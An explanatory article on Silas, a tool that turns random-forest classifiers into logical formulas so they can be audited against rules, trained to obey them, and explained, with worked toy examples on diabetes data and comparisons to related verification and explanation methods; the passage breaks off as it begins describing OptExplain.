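# Silas: explainable and verifiable machine learning from Jin Song Dong and colleagues

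## What Silas is and how it turns decision trees into logic

Silas is a machine-learning tool for data in tables, such as patient records or used-car auctions. It learns from labelled rows and then sorts new rows into classes. Unlike most such tools, it keeps the learned model in a form that logic software can work on. A user can check whether the model obeys a written rule, train a model that must obey it, and get the reasons for a prediction as conditions on the inputs. Hadrien Bride, Zhé Hóu, Jie Dong and Jin Song Dong started the project, working between Griffith University in Australia, the National University of Singapore and a Brisbane company, Dependable Intelligence.

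The project grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove that systems behave as intended. According to *What is Silas?*, a page on co-author Seyedali Mirjalili's website, Jin Song Dong co-founded PAT, a verification system with more than 4,000 registered users, and directed a Griffith research institute in 2017 and 2018. Hóu joined Griffith in 2017, after a call from Dong.

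The work began with a question from Maria Paola Bonacina, a specialist in automated reasoning (the use of software to draw logical inferences). She asked in 2017 how logical inference might extract, build or test explanations for the statistical inferences of machine learning. Bride, Dong and colleagues responded in 2018 with *Towards Dependable and Explainable Machine Learning Using Automated Reasoning*, a short conference paper that is mostly a plan. They wrote that machine learning had already been applied to automated reasoning. Sledgehammer, a component of the proof assistant Isabelle, uses it to pick out known facts that may help with a new proof. They knew of no application of automated reasoning to machine learning, but there was at least one, Rüdiger Ehlers's method for verifying neural networks with a logic solver, which the group cited a year later.

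Bride and colleagues planned to turn a model's trees into logical formulas and give them to a solver for three purposes. The first was to find the set of formulas with the greatest total weight that can all be true together, as a guide to the core reasons behind a class. The second was to find small sets of formulas that contradict each other, which would show where trees disagree. They hoped to use these contradictions to trim the trees or to train new ones on the points of disagreement. The third was to verify that a model meets a user's requirements. For example, if a model decides whether a machine on a network is secure, an administrator could check that it respects her own security requirements and insert decision nodes to enforce them where it doesn't. The first and third ideas became the core of the tool that followed, which has no module for finding contradictions.

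Bride, Hóu and colleagues (2019) presented Silas, and Bride, Cai and colleagues (2021) published the journal version in *Expert Systems with Applications*. The 2019 paper sets out three aims for a "white-box" method. Explainability means that people can interpret a model's inner workings and ask for the rationale behind its predictions. Verifiability means that they can formally check the model against their own specification. Interactability means that data engineers can steer the training so that the model conforms to the specification. One motivating case is lending, since some countries legally require lenders to give a reason when they reject a loan application.

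### Why trees

The group wanted a learning method that predicts well and that a logic solver can also handle. Neural networks perform very well but are hard to understand, while linear methods are easy to explain but often less accurate. Bayesian methods have a solid footing in probability, but the group judged them a poor fit for formal logic. Ensembles of decision trees met both requirements, at least for tabular data. Bride and colleagues cited benchmarks on such data in which trees sometimes beat deep learning. Trees also need less data preparation, and they closely resemble binary decision diagrams, which theorem provers and other verification tools already use widely.

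A large ensemble is still too big for people to read. Trees have a reputation for transparency because people can follow one short tree. But *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Silas model that needed 100 trees with more than 32,000 branches each, over three million in total, to score above 0.76 on a dataset of a million flights. (The score is ROC-AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The main advantage of trees is that every branch is already a logical condition, so software can translate the whole model into formulas without approximation.

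### Trees, splits and forests

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the training examples that reached it, and the tree outputs the share of each class among them. For example, a leaf with two negative examples and one positive gives a positive share of one third. The tree predicts the class with the largest share.

Silas builds a tree from the top down by repeatedly splitting the training data. At each node it looks for the test with the highest information gain, which is the drop in entropy from the parent node to its children. Entropy measures how mixed a group is. With two classes, it is 0 bits for a pure group and 1 bit for an even mixture. Zhang and colleagues' small example tree has thirteen training examples, five of one class and eight of the other, with an entropy of 0.96 bits. Its top test sends six of the eight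 into a leaf with entropy 0. The remaining seven examples, five of one class and two of the other, have an entropy of 0.86 bits. The average entropy over all thirteen is then 0.46 bits, so the test gains about 0.50 bits. The tree's other test splits those seven into groups of two against one and three against one. It gains less than 0.01 bits, and both of its leaves predict the same class, so it doesn't affect the tree's prediction.

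Deep trees tend to overfit, meaning that they fit the quirks of their training data and do worse on new data. The usual remedy is an ensemble of many trees. Silas's papers concentrate on the random forest, which relies on a technique called bagging. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, and considers only some of the features at each split. The examples that a tree's sample happened to miss, called its out-of-bag set, then serve as a test of that tree. To classify an input x, the forest combines the outputs tᵢ(x) of its trees using weights wᵢ:

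E(x) = w₁·t₁(x) + w₂·t₂(x) + … + wₘ·tₘ(x)

With weights that add up to 1, this is a weighted average, and the class with the largest result wins.

As a toy example, suppose a forest has three equally weighted trees that predict diabetes, each with a single test. The numbers are invented, but the features come from the Pima Indians diabetes dataset, a standard set of 768 patients that the group uses repeatedly.

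- Tree A gives a positive share of 0.8 if glucose is above 140, and 0.1 otherwise.
- Tree B gives 0.7 if body mass index (BMI) is above 30, and 0.3 otherwise.
- Tree C gives 0.6 if age is above 50, and 0.1 otherwise.

A patient with glucose 150, BMI 32 and age 40 gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The mean is 0.533, so the forest predicts positive. With three yes/no tests there are only eight kinds of patient:

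| Glucose above 140 | BMI above 30 | Age above 50 | Mean positive share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.700 | positive |
| yes | yes | no | 0.533 | positive |
| yes | no | yes | 0.567 | positive |
| yes | no | no | 0.400 | negative |
| no | yes | yes | 0.467 | negative |
| no | yes | no | 0.300 | negative |
| no | no | yes | 0.333 | negative |
| no | no | no | 0.167 | negative |

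So the forest predicts positive when glucose is above 140 and at least one of the other two tests comes out yes. No single tree contains that rule. In the fifth row, two of the three trees favour positive, but the forest predicts negative because it averages shares rather than counting votes.

The 2019 paper defines the sum of two trees' outputs as half their total. This works for two trees, but applying it one tree at a time to three makes the result depend on their order. The patient above would get 0.425 in the order A, B, C and 0.6 in the order C, B, A. The intended definition is surely an ordinary weighted average.

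### The formula language

Silas's language allows more complex tests in each node than widely used tree learners, which typically compare one feature with one threshold. A term can be a constant, a feature, or anything built from these with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. A formula can compare two terms, or state that a feature belongs to a set of values, as in "make is one of Ford, Mazda". Formulas can also use the connectives "not", "and", "or", "implies" and "exclusive or". A node could therefore test whether BMI, computed as weight / (height × height), is above 30, or hold an entire rule from a domain expert.

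Training may never find such a test. When Bride and colleagues calculate how much computation training takes, they count a search over one attribute at a time, for thresholds on numeric features and sets of values for features like the make of a car. They describe no search for compound tests. The language's extra expressiveness seems to matter mainly for what people write into a model and for the specifications they check it against.

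Silas analyzes these formulas with Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, and converts them directly into Z3's format. An SMT solver determines whether any assignment of values can make a formula true under the rules of arithmetic. It would find that no values satisfy "glucose > 140 and glucose < 100", but that some satisfy "glucose > 140 and BMI ≤ 30", and it can supply an example, such as glucose 141 and BMI 30. To prove that a statement always holds, one uses the solver to check that its negation can never be true. Such solvers handle simple thresholds well, but products of features can make formulas much harder to solve.

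### From tree to formula

Bride and colleagues define three levels of formula. A node formula is the test in a node. A branch formula states that if an input passes every test on the way to a leaf, the outcome y is that leaf's majority class. Where the path takes the "no" side of a test, the formula contains the test's negation, a detail that Zhang and colleagues spell out. The toy forest has these:

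| Tree | Node formula | Branch formulas |
|---|---|---|
| A | glucose > 140 | glucose > 140 → y = positive; ¬(glucose > 140) → y = negative |
| B | BMI > 30 | BMI > 30 → y = positive; ¬(BMI > 30) → y = negative |
| C | age > 50 | age > 50 → y = positive; ¬(age > 50) → y = negative |

The tree formula then joins the branches, and here the 2019 paper has a mistake. It joins them with "or" (∨), which for Tree A gives:

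(glucose > 140 → y = positive) ∨ (¬(glucose > 140) → y = negative)

An implication is true whenever its condition is false. The left half of the formula is therefore true if glucose is 140 or less, and the right half is true if glucose is above 140. The formula holds for every patient and every outcome, so it carries no information about the tree. The same happens in any tree with two or more leaves, because an input follows only one path and the implications for all the other leaves are true.

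Either of two small changes repairs it. One can join the implications with "and" (∧):

(glucose > 140 → y = positive) ∧ (¬(glucose > 140) → y = negative)

Or one can keep the "or" and let each branch state both the path and the outcome:

(glucose > 140 ∧ y = positive) ∨ (¬(glucose > 140) ∧ y = negative)

These are equivalent because every input follows exactly one path. In the 2018 paper, Bride and colleagues also joined all the paths leading to a class with "or", which was correct there because they defined a branch formula as the path alone, with no implication. The branch formula probably became an implication later, but the "or" was kept.

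Taken literally, the printed formula would make Silas's checks useless, because they would reject every model, good or bad, unless the rule was so weak that nothing could break it. For example, the solver could pair a patient whose glucose is 100 with a positive outcome, which Tree A never does, and report a broken rule. Since the 2019 paper reports models that pass, the mistake is most likely in the text and not in the software.

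Even the repaired formula loses the shares. Leaves at 0.8 and 0.6 both become "positive", and the fifth row of the table would come out wrong if only those labels were used. Zhang and colleagues keep the numbers by turning each branch into a rule that maps a path to the leaf's class counts, multiplied by the tree's weight. Exactly one rule per tree applies to any input, and adding up the rules that apply always gives the same answer as the original ensemble.

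Reasoning about a whole forest in this exact form means considering every way of picking one branch from each tree. The toy forest has eight combinations. In *Tree Ensemble Property Verification from A Testing Perspective*, Wang, Hou and colleagues give the example of ten trees with 32 leaves each, which allows up to 32¹⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Checking properties of tree ensembles is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. It was still an active research topic in 2026, when *OC-space* recast many such checks as searches through these combinations. Silas avoids searching these combinations by giving the solver one tree at a time.

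Four modules build on this logical form. Model Audit checks whether a trained model meets a user's specification. Enforcement Learning trains a model that is certain to meet the specification, whatever the training data. Model Insight describes in general terms which conditions lead the model to each class. Prediction Insight gives the conditions behind a single prediction and how much each feature contributed to it. Silas can also train models with more than two classes, but in 2019 the group had not yet worked out how to verify or explain them.

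## Checking a model against a rule, and training one that obeys it

Model Audit and Enforcement Learning both start from a specification, which the user writes in Silas's formula language. It has two parts, each a condition on the input. The condition s⊤ must hold whenever the model predicts positive, and s⊥ must hold whenever it predicts negative. A model obeys the specification if the following is true for every possible input x:

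(model predicts negative on x → s⊥(x)) ∧ (model predicts positive on x → s⊤(x))

"Every possible input" covers all combinations of feature values, not just the rows of a dataset. This makes a proof much stronger than a test, but the proof also has to hold for impossible patients, such as one with a negative age. Users can exclude these by adding realistic ranges to the conditions.

The simplest rules forbid a prediction for certain inputs. "Never positive when glucose is below 100" becomes s⊤ = (glucose ≥ 100), with s⊥ set to "true" because the rule doesn't limit negative predictions. A rule that requires a prediction sets the condition for the opposite prediction. Dong's talk slides, *Formal Analysis in Security*, give the example that a website with a certain kind of pop-up window must count as phishing. The model may then predict "not phishing" only for sites without one, so s⊥ is "no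 such pop-up".

The same form can express stability around one known input. The toy forest classifies the patient with glucose 150, BMI 32 and age 40 as positive. A doctor may want that prediction to stay the same if the glucose measurement is off by up to 5 points. She can forbid a negative prediction for anyone with the same BMI and age and a glucose level between 145 and 155.

Rules that compare two inputs don't fit in a Silas specification. Examples are monotonicity, such as requiring that a rise in glucose, with all else equal, never turns a positive prediction into a negative one, and individual fairness, which requires that similar people get the same answer. In *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021) reduce fairness to stability around one person at a time and report the share of people in a test set for whom this stability holds. A Silas user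 could do the same with one specification per person, but this would prove nothing about anyone else.

This limit comes from the form of the specification, not from checking trees separately. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) proves that the score of a model predicting ground movement in earthquakes never falls as shaking gets stronger. If no tree's score falls, the sum of the scores can't fall either, so it's enough to compare two inputs within each tree. Each of the 100 checks took under a second, while a single query about the whole model took 480 seconds.

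### One query per tree

Model Audit sends Z3 one query for each tree. With Fₜ as the tree's formula (in the repaired version, with "and" between the branches), the query is:

Fₜ ∧ ¬((y = negative → s⊥(x)) ∧ (y = positive → s⊤(x)))

A solution is an input x for which the tree gives an answer y that the rule forbids. If Z3 proves there is no solution, the tree obeys the rule. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel.

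Tree A passes the glucose rule because it predicts positive only when glucose is above 140. Tree B fails because it predicts positive for a patient with glucose 90 and BMI 35. Tree C fails on a patient with glucose 90 and age 60.

Bride and colleagues prove that if every tree obeys a specification, so does the forest. Suppose the forest predicts positive for some patient, which means the weighted average of the trees' positive shares is above one half. At least one tree must have a positive share above one half, because an average can't exceed all the numbers in it. That tree predicts positive and obeys the specification, so s⊤ holds for this patient. The same argument with the classes swapped covers negative predictions. The result also holds for exact ties as long as the trees and the forest break them the same way.

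The proof requires non-negative weights. Bride and colleagues write that their techniques also apply to boosting, which trains trees in sequence so that each one corrects for the errors of earlier ones. Some boosting methods can give a negative weight to a tree that does worse than chance. For example, two trees with positive shares of 0.4 and 0.1 both predict negative, but with weights of 2 and −1 they combine to 0.7, a positive prediction.

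### What the audit misses

A forest can obey a rule that some of its trees break. In the toy forest, patients with glucose of 140 or less never get a mean positive share above 0.467, so the forest never predicts positive for glucose below 100. The audit still rejects the forest because trees B and C break the rule. Bride and colleagues acknowledge that the other trees can outvote one that breaks the rule. In formal methods terms, the audit is sound but not complete.

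In practice the requirement is very strict. A rule of the form "never positive in this region" passes only if every tree predicts negative everywhere in the region. But random forests work well because their trees differ. Tree B doesn't test glucose, so it can obey such a rule about glucose only if it never predicts positive. In a forest of hundreds of trees, at least one will usually predict positive somewhere in the region. A pass proves that the forest obeys the rule, but most ordinary forests will probably fail, including many that obey it.

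When the check fails, it gives a specific input that the user can run through the whole forest. If the forest also gives the forbidden answer, it breaks the rule. If it doesn't, as with the patient who has glucose 90 and BMI 35, the user still doesn't know whether the forest can break the rule.

With more than two classes, the check isn't even sound. Suppose one tree gives three classes the shares (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another gives (0, 0.4, 0.6). The first tree predicts class 1 and the second class 3, so both obey the rule "never class 2". But their average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so the forest predicts class 2. This happens because the forest averages shares. If each tree instead cast one vote for the class it predicts, a class would need at least one vote to win, and the theorem would hold for any number of classes.

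Bride and colleagues gave up completeness so that they could verify large models. A forest of 1,000 trees, each 10 levels deep, has about a million leaves but up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of them.

### The used-car test

The group tried the audit on Kick, a dataset of 72,983 used cars sold at auction, in which the task is to tell good buys from bad ones. In their invented scenario, a manufacturer has recalled one model from one year, and the user wants to know whether the classifier already avoids those cars. With "positive" meaning a good buy, the rule is:

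y = positive → ¬(make = B ∧ model = C ∧ year = YY)

Bride and colleagues timed this check on forests of various sizes. The time grew linearly with the number of trees and exponentially with their depth, since each extra level can double the number of leaves. Raising the depth limit from 16 to 32 made little difference because many trees stopped growing before they reached 32. Checking a forest of 1,000 trees with a depth limit of 32 took less than 20 minutes, and models that passed took about as long to check as models that failed.

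So the check scales, at least for one simple rule on one dataset. The 2019 paper doesn't report how often the audit rejects forests that obey the rule. That rate would matter more to a user than the timings.

A rule like this also barely needs a solver. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler way to check a single tree. The method records the range of every feature that leads to each leaf, then looks for leaves with the wrong class whose ranges overlap the inputs in question. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Z3 becomes useful when a test or a rule contains arithmetic, such as the formula for BMI, but the Kick rule contains none.

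### Building the rule in

If a model fails, the user can train a new one with Enforcement Learning. It first deletes every training example whose label contradicts the specification. Then it grows trees on the remaining data and adds two tests at the top of each tree. An input that fails s⊤ goes to a fixed negative leaf, and an input that fails s⊥ goes to a fixed positive leaf. Only inputs that satisfy both conditions reach the learned tree, where either answer is allowed. Every tree therefore obeys the specification, and the forest does too, by the theorem.

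For the glucose rule, the first step deletes all patients who have diabetes and a glucose level below 100. The second step puts the test "glucose ≥ 100" at the top of each tree and gives anyone who fails it a positive share of 0. The test of s⊥ has no effect here because that condition is always true. The new forest passes the audit.

Suppose, for simplicity, that trees A, B and C stay the same below the new test. The forest then makes the same predictions as before, since it already obeyed the rule, but some of its scores change. A patient with glucose 95, BMI 35 and age 60 drops from 0.467 to 0, so she now ranks below a patient with glucose 120, BMI 25 and age 40, who scores 0.167. This matters if a clinic uses the scores to decide whom to examine first.

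The guarantee fails only if both conditions are false for some input, because the rule then forbids both answers and no classifier can obey it. Suppose a hospital adds the rule "always positive when BMI is above 40". A patient with glucose 90 and BMI 45 then has no permitted answer, and the tree's output depends on which test comes first. Bride and colleagues call the resulting trees valid by construction without mentioning this case. A single Z3 query before training would catch it by searching for an input that makes both conditions false.

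The 2019 paper doesn't report accuracy with and without enforcement, though Dong lists good predictive performance as one of the method's aims. Inside the rule's region, accuracy depends on whether the rule is right. Outside it, the deletion step can reduce accuracy. Suppose Tree B's leaf for BMI above 30 holds 80 patients. Sixty of them have glucose of 100 or more, and 35 of those have diabetes. The other 20 have lower glucose, and 8 of those have diabetes. Deleting these 8 lowers the leaf's positive share from 43/80 (0.54) to 35/72 (0.49), so the leaf switches to negative. But only patients with glucose of 100 or more reach this leaf in the new tree, and their positive share is 35/60 (0.58). Deleting everyone below 100 before growing the tree would be better. The guarantee doesn't depend on the deletions, because the tests on top are enough to enforce the rule.

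Enforcement Learning also enforces mistaken rules as well as correct ones. If a user types "above" instead of "below", it deletes the records of every patient with diabetes whose glucose is above 100, and the trained model classifies everyone in that range as negative. Model Audit then certifies the result. A test on the original data would show a collapse in accuracy, and the number of deleted rows would be another warning. But a correct rule can also conflict with the data. In the recall scenario, the old records may well list the faulty cars as good buys because the sales came before the recall. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether to trust the rule or the data.

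### How Silas compares with other methods

Bride and colleagues sum up the alternatives in a table, which credits only Silas with all four features:

| | Prediction | Explanation | Verification | Correct by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | yes | with add-on packages | no | no |
| Other tree ensembles | yes | with add-on packages | not for large models | no |
| Silas | yes | yes | yes | yes |

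The last column is the least convincing. Since every tree in an enforced forest has the same two tests at the top, the forest is equivalent to an ordinary forest with an if-statement in front of it. The same if-statement would give any other classifier, such as a neural network, the same guarantee. Silas adds convenience, since the rule becomes part of the model and the same tool can audit it.

Other groups have also built requirements into training, in ways that an if-statement can't replicate. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees*, by Nanfack, Temple and Frénay, surveys methods for learning trees under constraints, such as a ban on using two particular features in the same branch. Ranzato and colleagues train trees for both accuracy and individual fairness. Their models were on average 35% to 45% fairer than ordinary tree ensembles and 3.6% less accurate. Their method improves a fairness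 score, while Enforcement Learning guarantees that the model obeys its rule, but Silas can't express individual fairness.

The paper's "no" for verifying neural networks was already too harsh in 2019. Ehlers's method used an approximation of the network to speed up an exact search, but the paper discounts it because it works on an approximation. The field has grown a lot since then. According to *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), most work on verifying and testing fairness has dealt with deep neural networks, and trees have had less attention. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) cites a 2024 method that verifies neural network properties that involve pairs of inputs.

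For tree ensembles, the table compares Silas with the exact method of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, which checks a rule against every combination of leaves that an input can reach. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes their method as practical for up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20, on data with few features. Silas handled 1,000 trees with depth 32, but it checks whether every tree obeys the rule, while their method checks whether the forest as a whole does. Silas's condition is much easier to check but much harder for a forest to satisfy.

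Silva, a tool by Ranzato and Zanella, searches a box of inputs around a given one for an input that gets a different answer. If it runs out of time, it lists the answers it couldn't rule out. For ordinary threshold tests on numeric features, a finished search is sound and complete. Many tools split a categorical feature such as colour into separate yes/no columns for black and white, and a box over those columns includes an object that is neither. Silva could therefore report a violation by an object that can't exist, until Ranzato and colleagues required exactly one column to be "yes". Silas doesn't have this problem, because its formulas treat colour as one feature with one value.

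The closest alternative to Model Audit is probably *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020), which also uses SMT queries but applies them to the whole ensemble. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2021), Devos and colleagues treat verification as an optimization problem instead. For the glucose rule, that would mean finding the highest score that any patient below 100 can get. Their tool, Veritas, gives upper and lower bounds if it can't find the exact answer in time. An upper bound below one half would prove the rule, even if individual trees violated it.

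Exact checks are still slow for some models. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), robustness checks took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. But the worst case is often avoidable, because many combinations of leaves have contradictory conditions, and *OC-space* reports that a program can often list all the remaining combinations. The claim that only Silas can verify large forests therefore looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2019, although none of these results comes from a direct comparison on the same forests and rules.

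Calzavara and colleagues can check trees separately and still get an exact answer, at least for robustness against small changes to an input. They illustrate the difficulty with three trees that test the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. An attacker who can change a value of 11 by up to 2 can fool either of the first two trees, but not both at once, since one attack needs a lower value and the other a higher one. At least two of the three trees are always right, so the majority vote is too. An audit in Silas's style would still reject this ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues prune their trees so that thresholds on the same feature in different trees differ by more than twice the attacker's maximum change. Attacks on different trees then can't conflict, and a program can work out the ensemble's robustness from the individual trees in nearly linear time. The method loses some accuracy and doesn't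 cover general written rules.

Silas's developers also tried the exact route. Wang and colleagues, including Hóu, built a sound and complete checker, but it could handle only forests whose number of trees and depth added up to 15 or less, so they switched to searching for violations. Their tool checks a simplified copy of the forest to find regions where it seems to break the rule, then generates sample inputs there and runs them through the original. In one test, a doctor's rule required a positive diagnosis for patients within certain ranges. The tool found a case within those ranges, with glucose 157.64 and age 21, that a forest of 100 trees classified as negative. Such a case proves that the model breaks the rule, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model obeys it. With Model Audit, by contrast, only a pass is conclusive. Neither tool would give a conclusive result for a forest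 like the toy example, which obeys the rule even though some of its trees vote the other way.

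## Explaining a model and its individual predictions

An audit checks only the rules a user thinks to write down. Silas's other two modules show what a model relies on, so an expert can notice something odd without having a rule in mind.

### The core reasons for a class

Model Insight looks for the conditions that typically lead a model to predict a given class. It collects every branch that predicts the class and weights each one by one minus the entropy of its leaf, so a branch with a pure leaf weighs 1 and one with an evenly mixed leaf weighs 0. The solver Z3 then finds the heaviest set of branches whose conditions can all hold at once, which Bride and colleagues call the max-sat core. They presumably give the solver only the conditions on the path to each leaf, because full implications ending in "y = positive" can always be true together, and every branch would end up in the core.

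The toy forest has three positive branches:

| Branch | Positive share | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| glucose > 140 | 0.8 | 0.278 |
| BMI > 30 | 0.7 | 0.119 |
| age > 50 | 0.6 | 0.029 |

A single patient can meet all three conditions, so the core for "positive" is glucose above 140, BMI above 30 and age above 50. The core describes only the clearest positive cases, since the forest also predicts positive for the 40-year-old patient with glucose 150 and BMI 32.

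A fourth tree might have a positive leaf for patients whose BMI is 25 or less. If the leaf's positive share is 0.65, its branch has a weight of 0.066. This branch contradicts Tree B's, which has a higher weight, so the solver drops the new one. With a positive share of 0.9, the new branch would have a weight of 0.531, and the solver would drop Tree B's branch instead. The weight doesn't depend on the number of patients in the leaf. A leaf with two patients, both diabetic, has a weight of 1, while a leaf with 80 diabetics among 100 patients has a weight of 0.278.

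The core can even point to the wrong inputs, because it leaves out the branches that predict the other class. In a forest of three trees, for example, one tree might give a positive share of 1 for glucose above 140 and 0 otherwise, while the other two give 0 above 140 and 0.8 otherwise. This forest predicts positive only at 140 or below, where the mean share is 0.533. But the first tree's positive branch has a weight of 1, and the other two trees' positive branches have a combined weight of 0.556, so the core for "positive" is glucose above 140. This example is contrived, and real cores probably seldom fail this badly. Running an input from the core through the forest would reveal the error.

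Bride and colleagues were more concerned about narrow cores. With all branches included, the core covered a very small set of inputs for which the model was very confident, because each extra condition leaves fewer inputs that can meet all of them. They judged this too specific for a general explanation, so Model Insight computes the core from a sample of the trees, branches and nodes. In the toy forest, leaving out Tree C widens the core to glucose above 140 and BMI above 30, which includes the 40-year-old. Leaving out Tree A instead gives BMI above 30 and age above 50, but the forest predicts negative for such patients if their glucose is 140 or less. A wider core may therefore be less accurate, and the explanation a user gets depends on the sample.

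### The diabetes studies

The group tried this twice on the Pima diabetes data. In 2018, Bride and colleagues compared the cores of the two classes. They listed an age of 30 to 34 and one or two pregnancies among the key indicators of diabetes. An age of 21 or 22 and no pregnancies strongly indicated no diabetes. Insulin wasn't a strong indicator of either class, which they took as a sign that data scientists could rework that feature.

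These ranges mark where the conditions of many positive branches overlap, and they aren't medical findings. An upper limit of 34 may come from a few branches that happened to split there, so it doesn't mean that the risk falls after 34.

The 2019 study used a forest of 100 trees, the best model from a tenfold cross-validation. Model Insight produced a table of conditions for each class and a pie chart of how much each feature mattered. Age scored 26.55%, which Bride and colleagues interpret as its contribution to the model's decision-making. They suggest that medical practitioners compare the chart and the table with their own knowledge. The percentage is hard to interpret, though, because the paper gives no formula for it. The percentage also doesn't show whether a higher age makes the model more or less likely to predict diabetes. Both papers warn that the 768 patients may not represent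 a larger population.

### Reasons for a single prediction

Prediction Insight joins the conditions of every branch that an input follows, one branch per tree. For the patient with glucose 150, BMI 32 and age 40, the result is:

glucose > 140 ∧ BMI > 30 ∧ age ≤ 50

Anyone who meets these conditions reaches the same leaf in every tree and so gets the same score, 0.533. This guarantee is exact and requires almost no computation.

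But the conditions can include more than the prediction needs. Without the age condition, the score is either 0.533 or 0.7, so the prediction stays positive. The other two conditions are needed because this patient's score would fall to 0.4 with a BMI of 30 or less, and to 0.3 with glucose of 140 or less. The problem is worse in large forests. A hundred deep trees can put so many thresholds on each feature that the joined conditions allow only a narrow range around the patient's own values, and the explanation may apply to hardly anyone else.

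In the 2019 example, the model gives a patient a 62.96% chance of having diabetes. A chart shows how much each feature contributes and the range in which it contributes. The percentage is an average of shares from the forest's trees and may not match the real rate of diabetes among similar patients.

### Removing the conditions that aren't needed

Another line of research looks for minimal sufficient reasons, also known as abductive explanations. For an input v with prediction c, such a reason is a set X of features for which the following holds:

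for every input x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) → the model predicts c on x

No feature can leave the set without breaking this guarantee. For the toy patient, the only such set is glucose and BMI.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that even checking whether a set of feature values is a minimal reason is D^P-complete for random forests, so a method that is always fast is unlikely to exist. The check must show both that the set suffices and that every smaller one fails. Their tool uses a SAT solver, which handles only true/false variables, so it replaces each number with the interval between neighbouring thresholds. Despite the hardness result, it usually took less than a second on forests of 100 trees with depths of 3 to 8, and it was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 inputs. Anchor approximates sufficient reasons by making small changes to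 the input (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026) and gives no guarantee. Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020), recommends provable reasons partly to check heuristic ones like Anchor's.

The 2021 method assumes that each tree casts one vote. Silas averages shares, so that method could give wrong reasons for its forests. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues present a method that handles numerical scores in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2022). It fixes some of the input's features and uses a MaxSAT solver to find the largest lead that another class could get over the predicted one. If no class can catch up, the fixed features are enough to guarantee the prediction. The method starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the toy patient, it would free age but keep BMI and glucose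 fixed.

They tested this on boosted trees, where it took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and 42 seconds at most. An earlier method using Z3, the solver in Silas, averaged 16.7 seconds and once took almost 25 minutes. A Silas forest would fit the same encoding if one copied each tree once per class and used that class's shares as the leaf values.

*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) also covers forests with weighted votes, but its definition counts only the share of each tree's top class. For a toy patient with low glucose, BMI above 30 and age above 50, that gives 1.3 for positive and 0.9 for negative, so the prediction is positive. Silas would predict negative because it also counts the shares of each tree's other classes.

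The main contribution of Izza and colleagues is to widen the reasons. A reason that fixes glucose at 150 and BMI at 32 applies to very few people. They look for the ranges that cover as much of the input space as possible while still guaranteeing the prediction. In the toy forest, these are glucose above 140 and BMI above 30. One solver proposes the largest candidate ranges, and another searches inside them for an input with a different prediction. Each such counterexample rules out some candidates, and the search ends when no counterexamples remain. On majority-vote forests for 12 datasets, the fastest version finished every test and averaged about 33 seconds. For half of the datasets, the ranges covered at least twice as much of the input space as those from an earlier method.

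These methods are still slow on large models. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, report that the MaxSAT method needed more than 3,000 seconds per input for tree ensembles trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They propose using ensembles of separate rules instead. Explaining these took about 1,000 seconds for the more accurate models and 25 seconds for the less accurate ones. Prediction Insight gives longer explanations but follows only one path per tree, so it remains practical for a model with millions of branches.

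CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, describes a faster compromise for boosted trees in the documentation of its explanation library. For each tree separately, the method finds the lowest score that the tree can give while the chosen features stay fixed. If the sum of these scores still favours the predicted class, the features suffice. This takes linear time and keeps the guarantee, but the reason may include unnecessary features, since the lowest scores in different trees may require contradictory inputs. The same method would improve Model Audit, which couldn't prove that the toy forest obeys the glucose rule. Averaging the highest scores that the forest's trees can give to patients with glucose below 100 is enough to prove it.

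Minimal reasons guarantee the class but not the score. For example, when glucose is above 140 and BMI is above 30, the score can be either 0.533 or 0.7. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) aims to fill this gap by explaining a model's confidence. Prediction Insight's longer list fixes both the class and the score.

### Importance scores

Silas's importance scores are inspired by two popular tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction's score among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the score when its value becomes known, across every possible order of revealing the features. Bride and colleagues suggest showing SHAP scores next to the conditions from Prediction Insight.

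SHAP values and minimal reasons can seem to disagree. Suppose half of all patients fall on each side of each test in the toy forest, so that the average score is 0.433. The 40-year-old scores 0.533, or 0.1 above average. SHAP would assign +0.117 to glucose, +0.067 to BMI and −0.083 to age. Age gets a larger value than BMI in absolute terms, yet changing the patient's age can't change the predicted class, while changing the BMI can. A rejected loan applicant would probably want both the SHAP values, which show how much each feature raised or lowered the score, and a minimal reason, which shows which facts are enough to determine the class.

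### OptExplain and ProClass

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Silas, returned to the problem of explaining a whole model. They wrote that the sampling in Model Insight was hard to tune, that different settings could give vastly different explanations, and that the defaults often led to very simple explanations that diverged from the model. Their replacement, OptExplain, turns every branch into a rule and shrinks the set in five steps:

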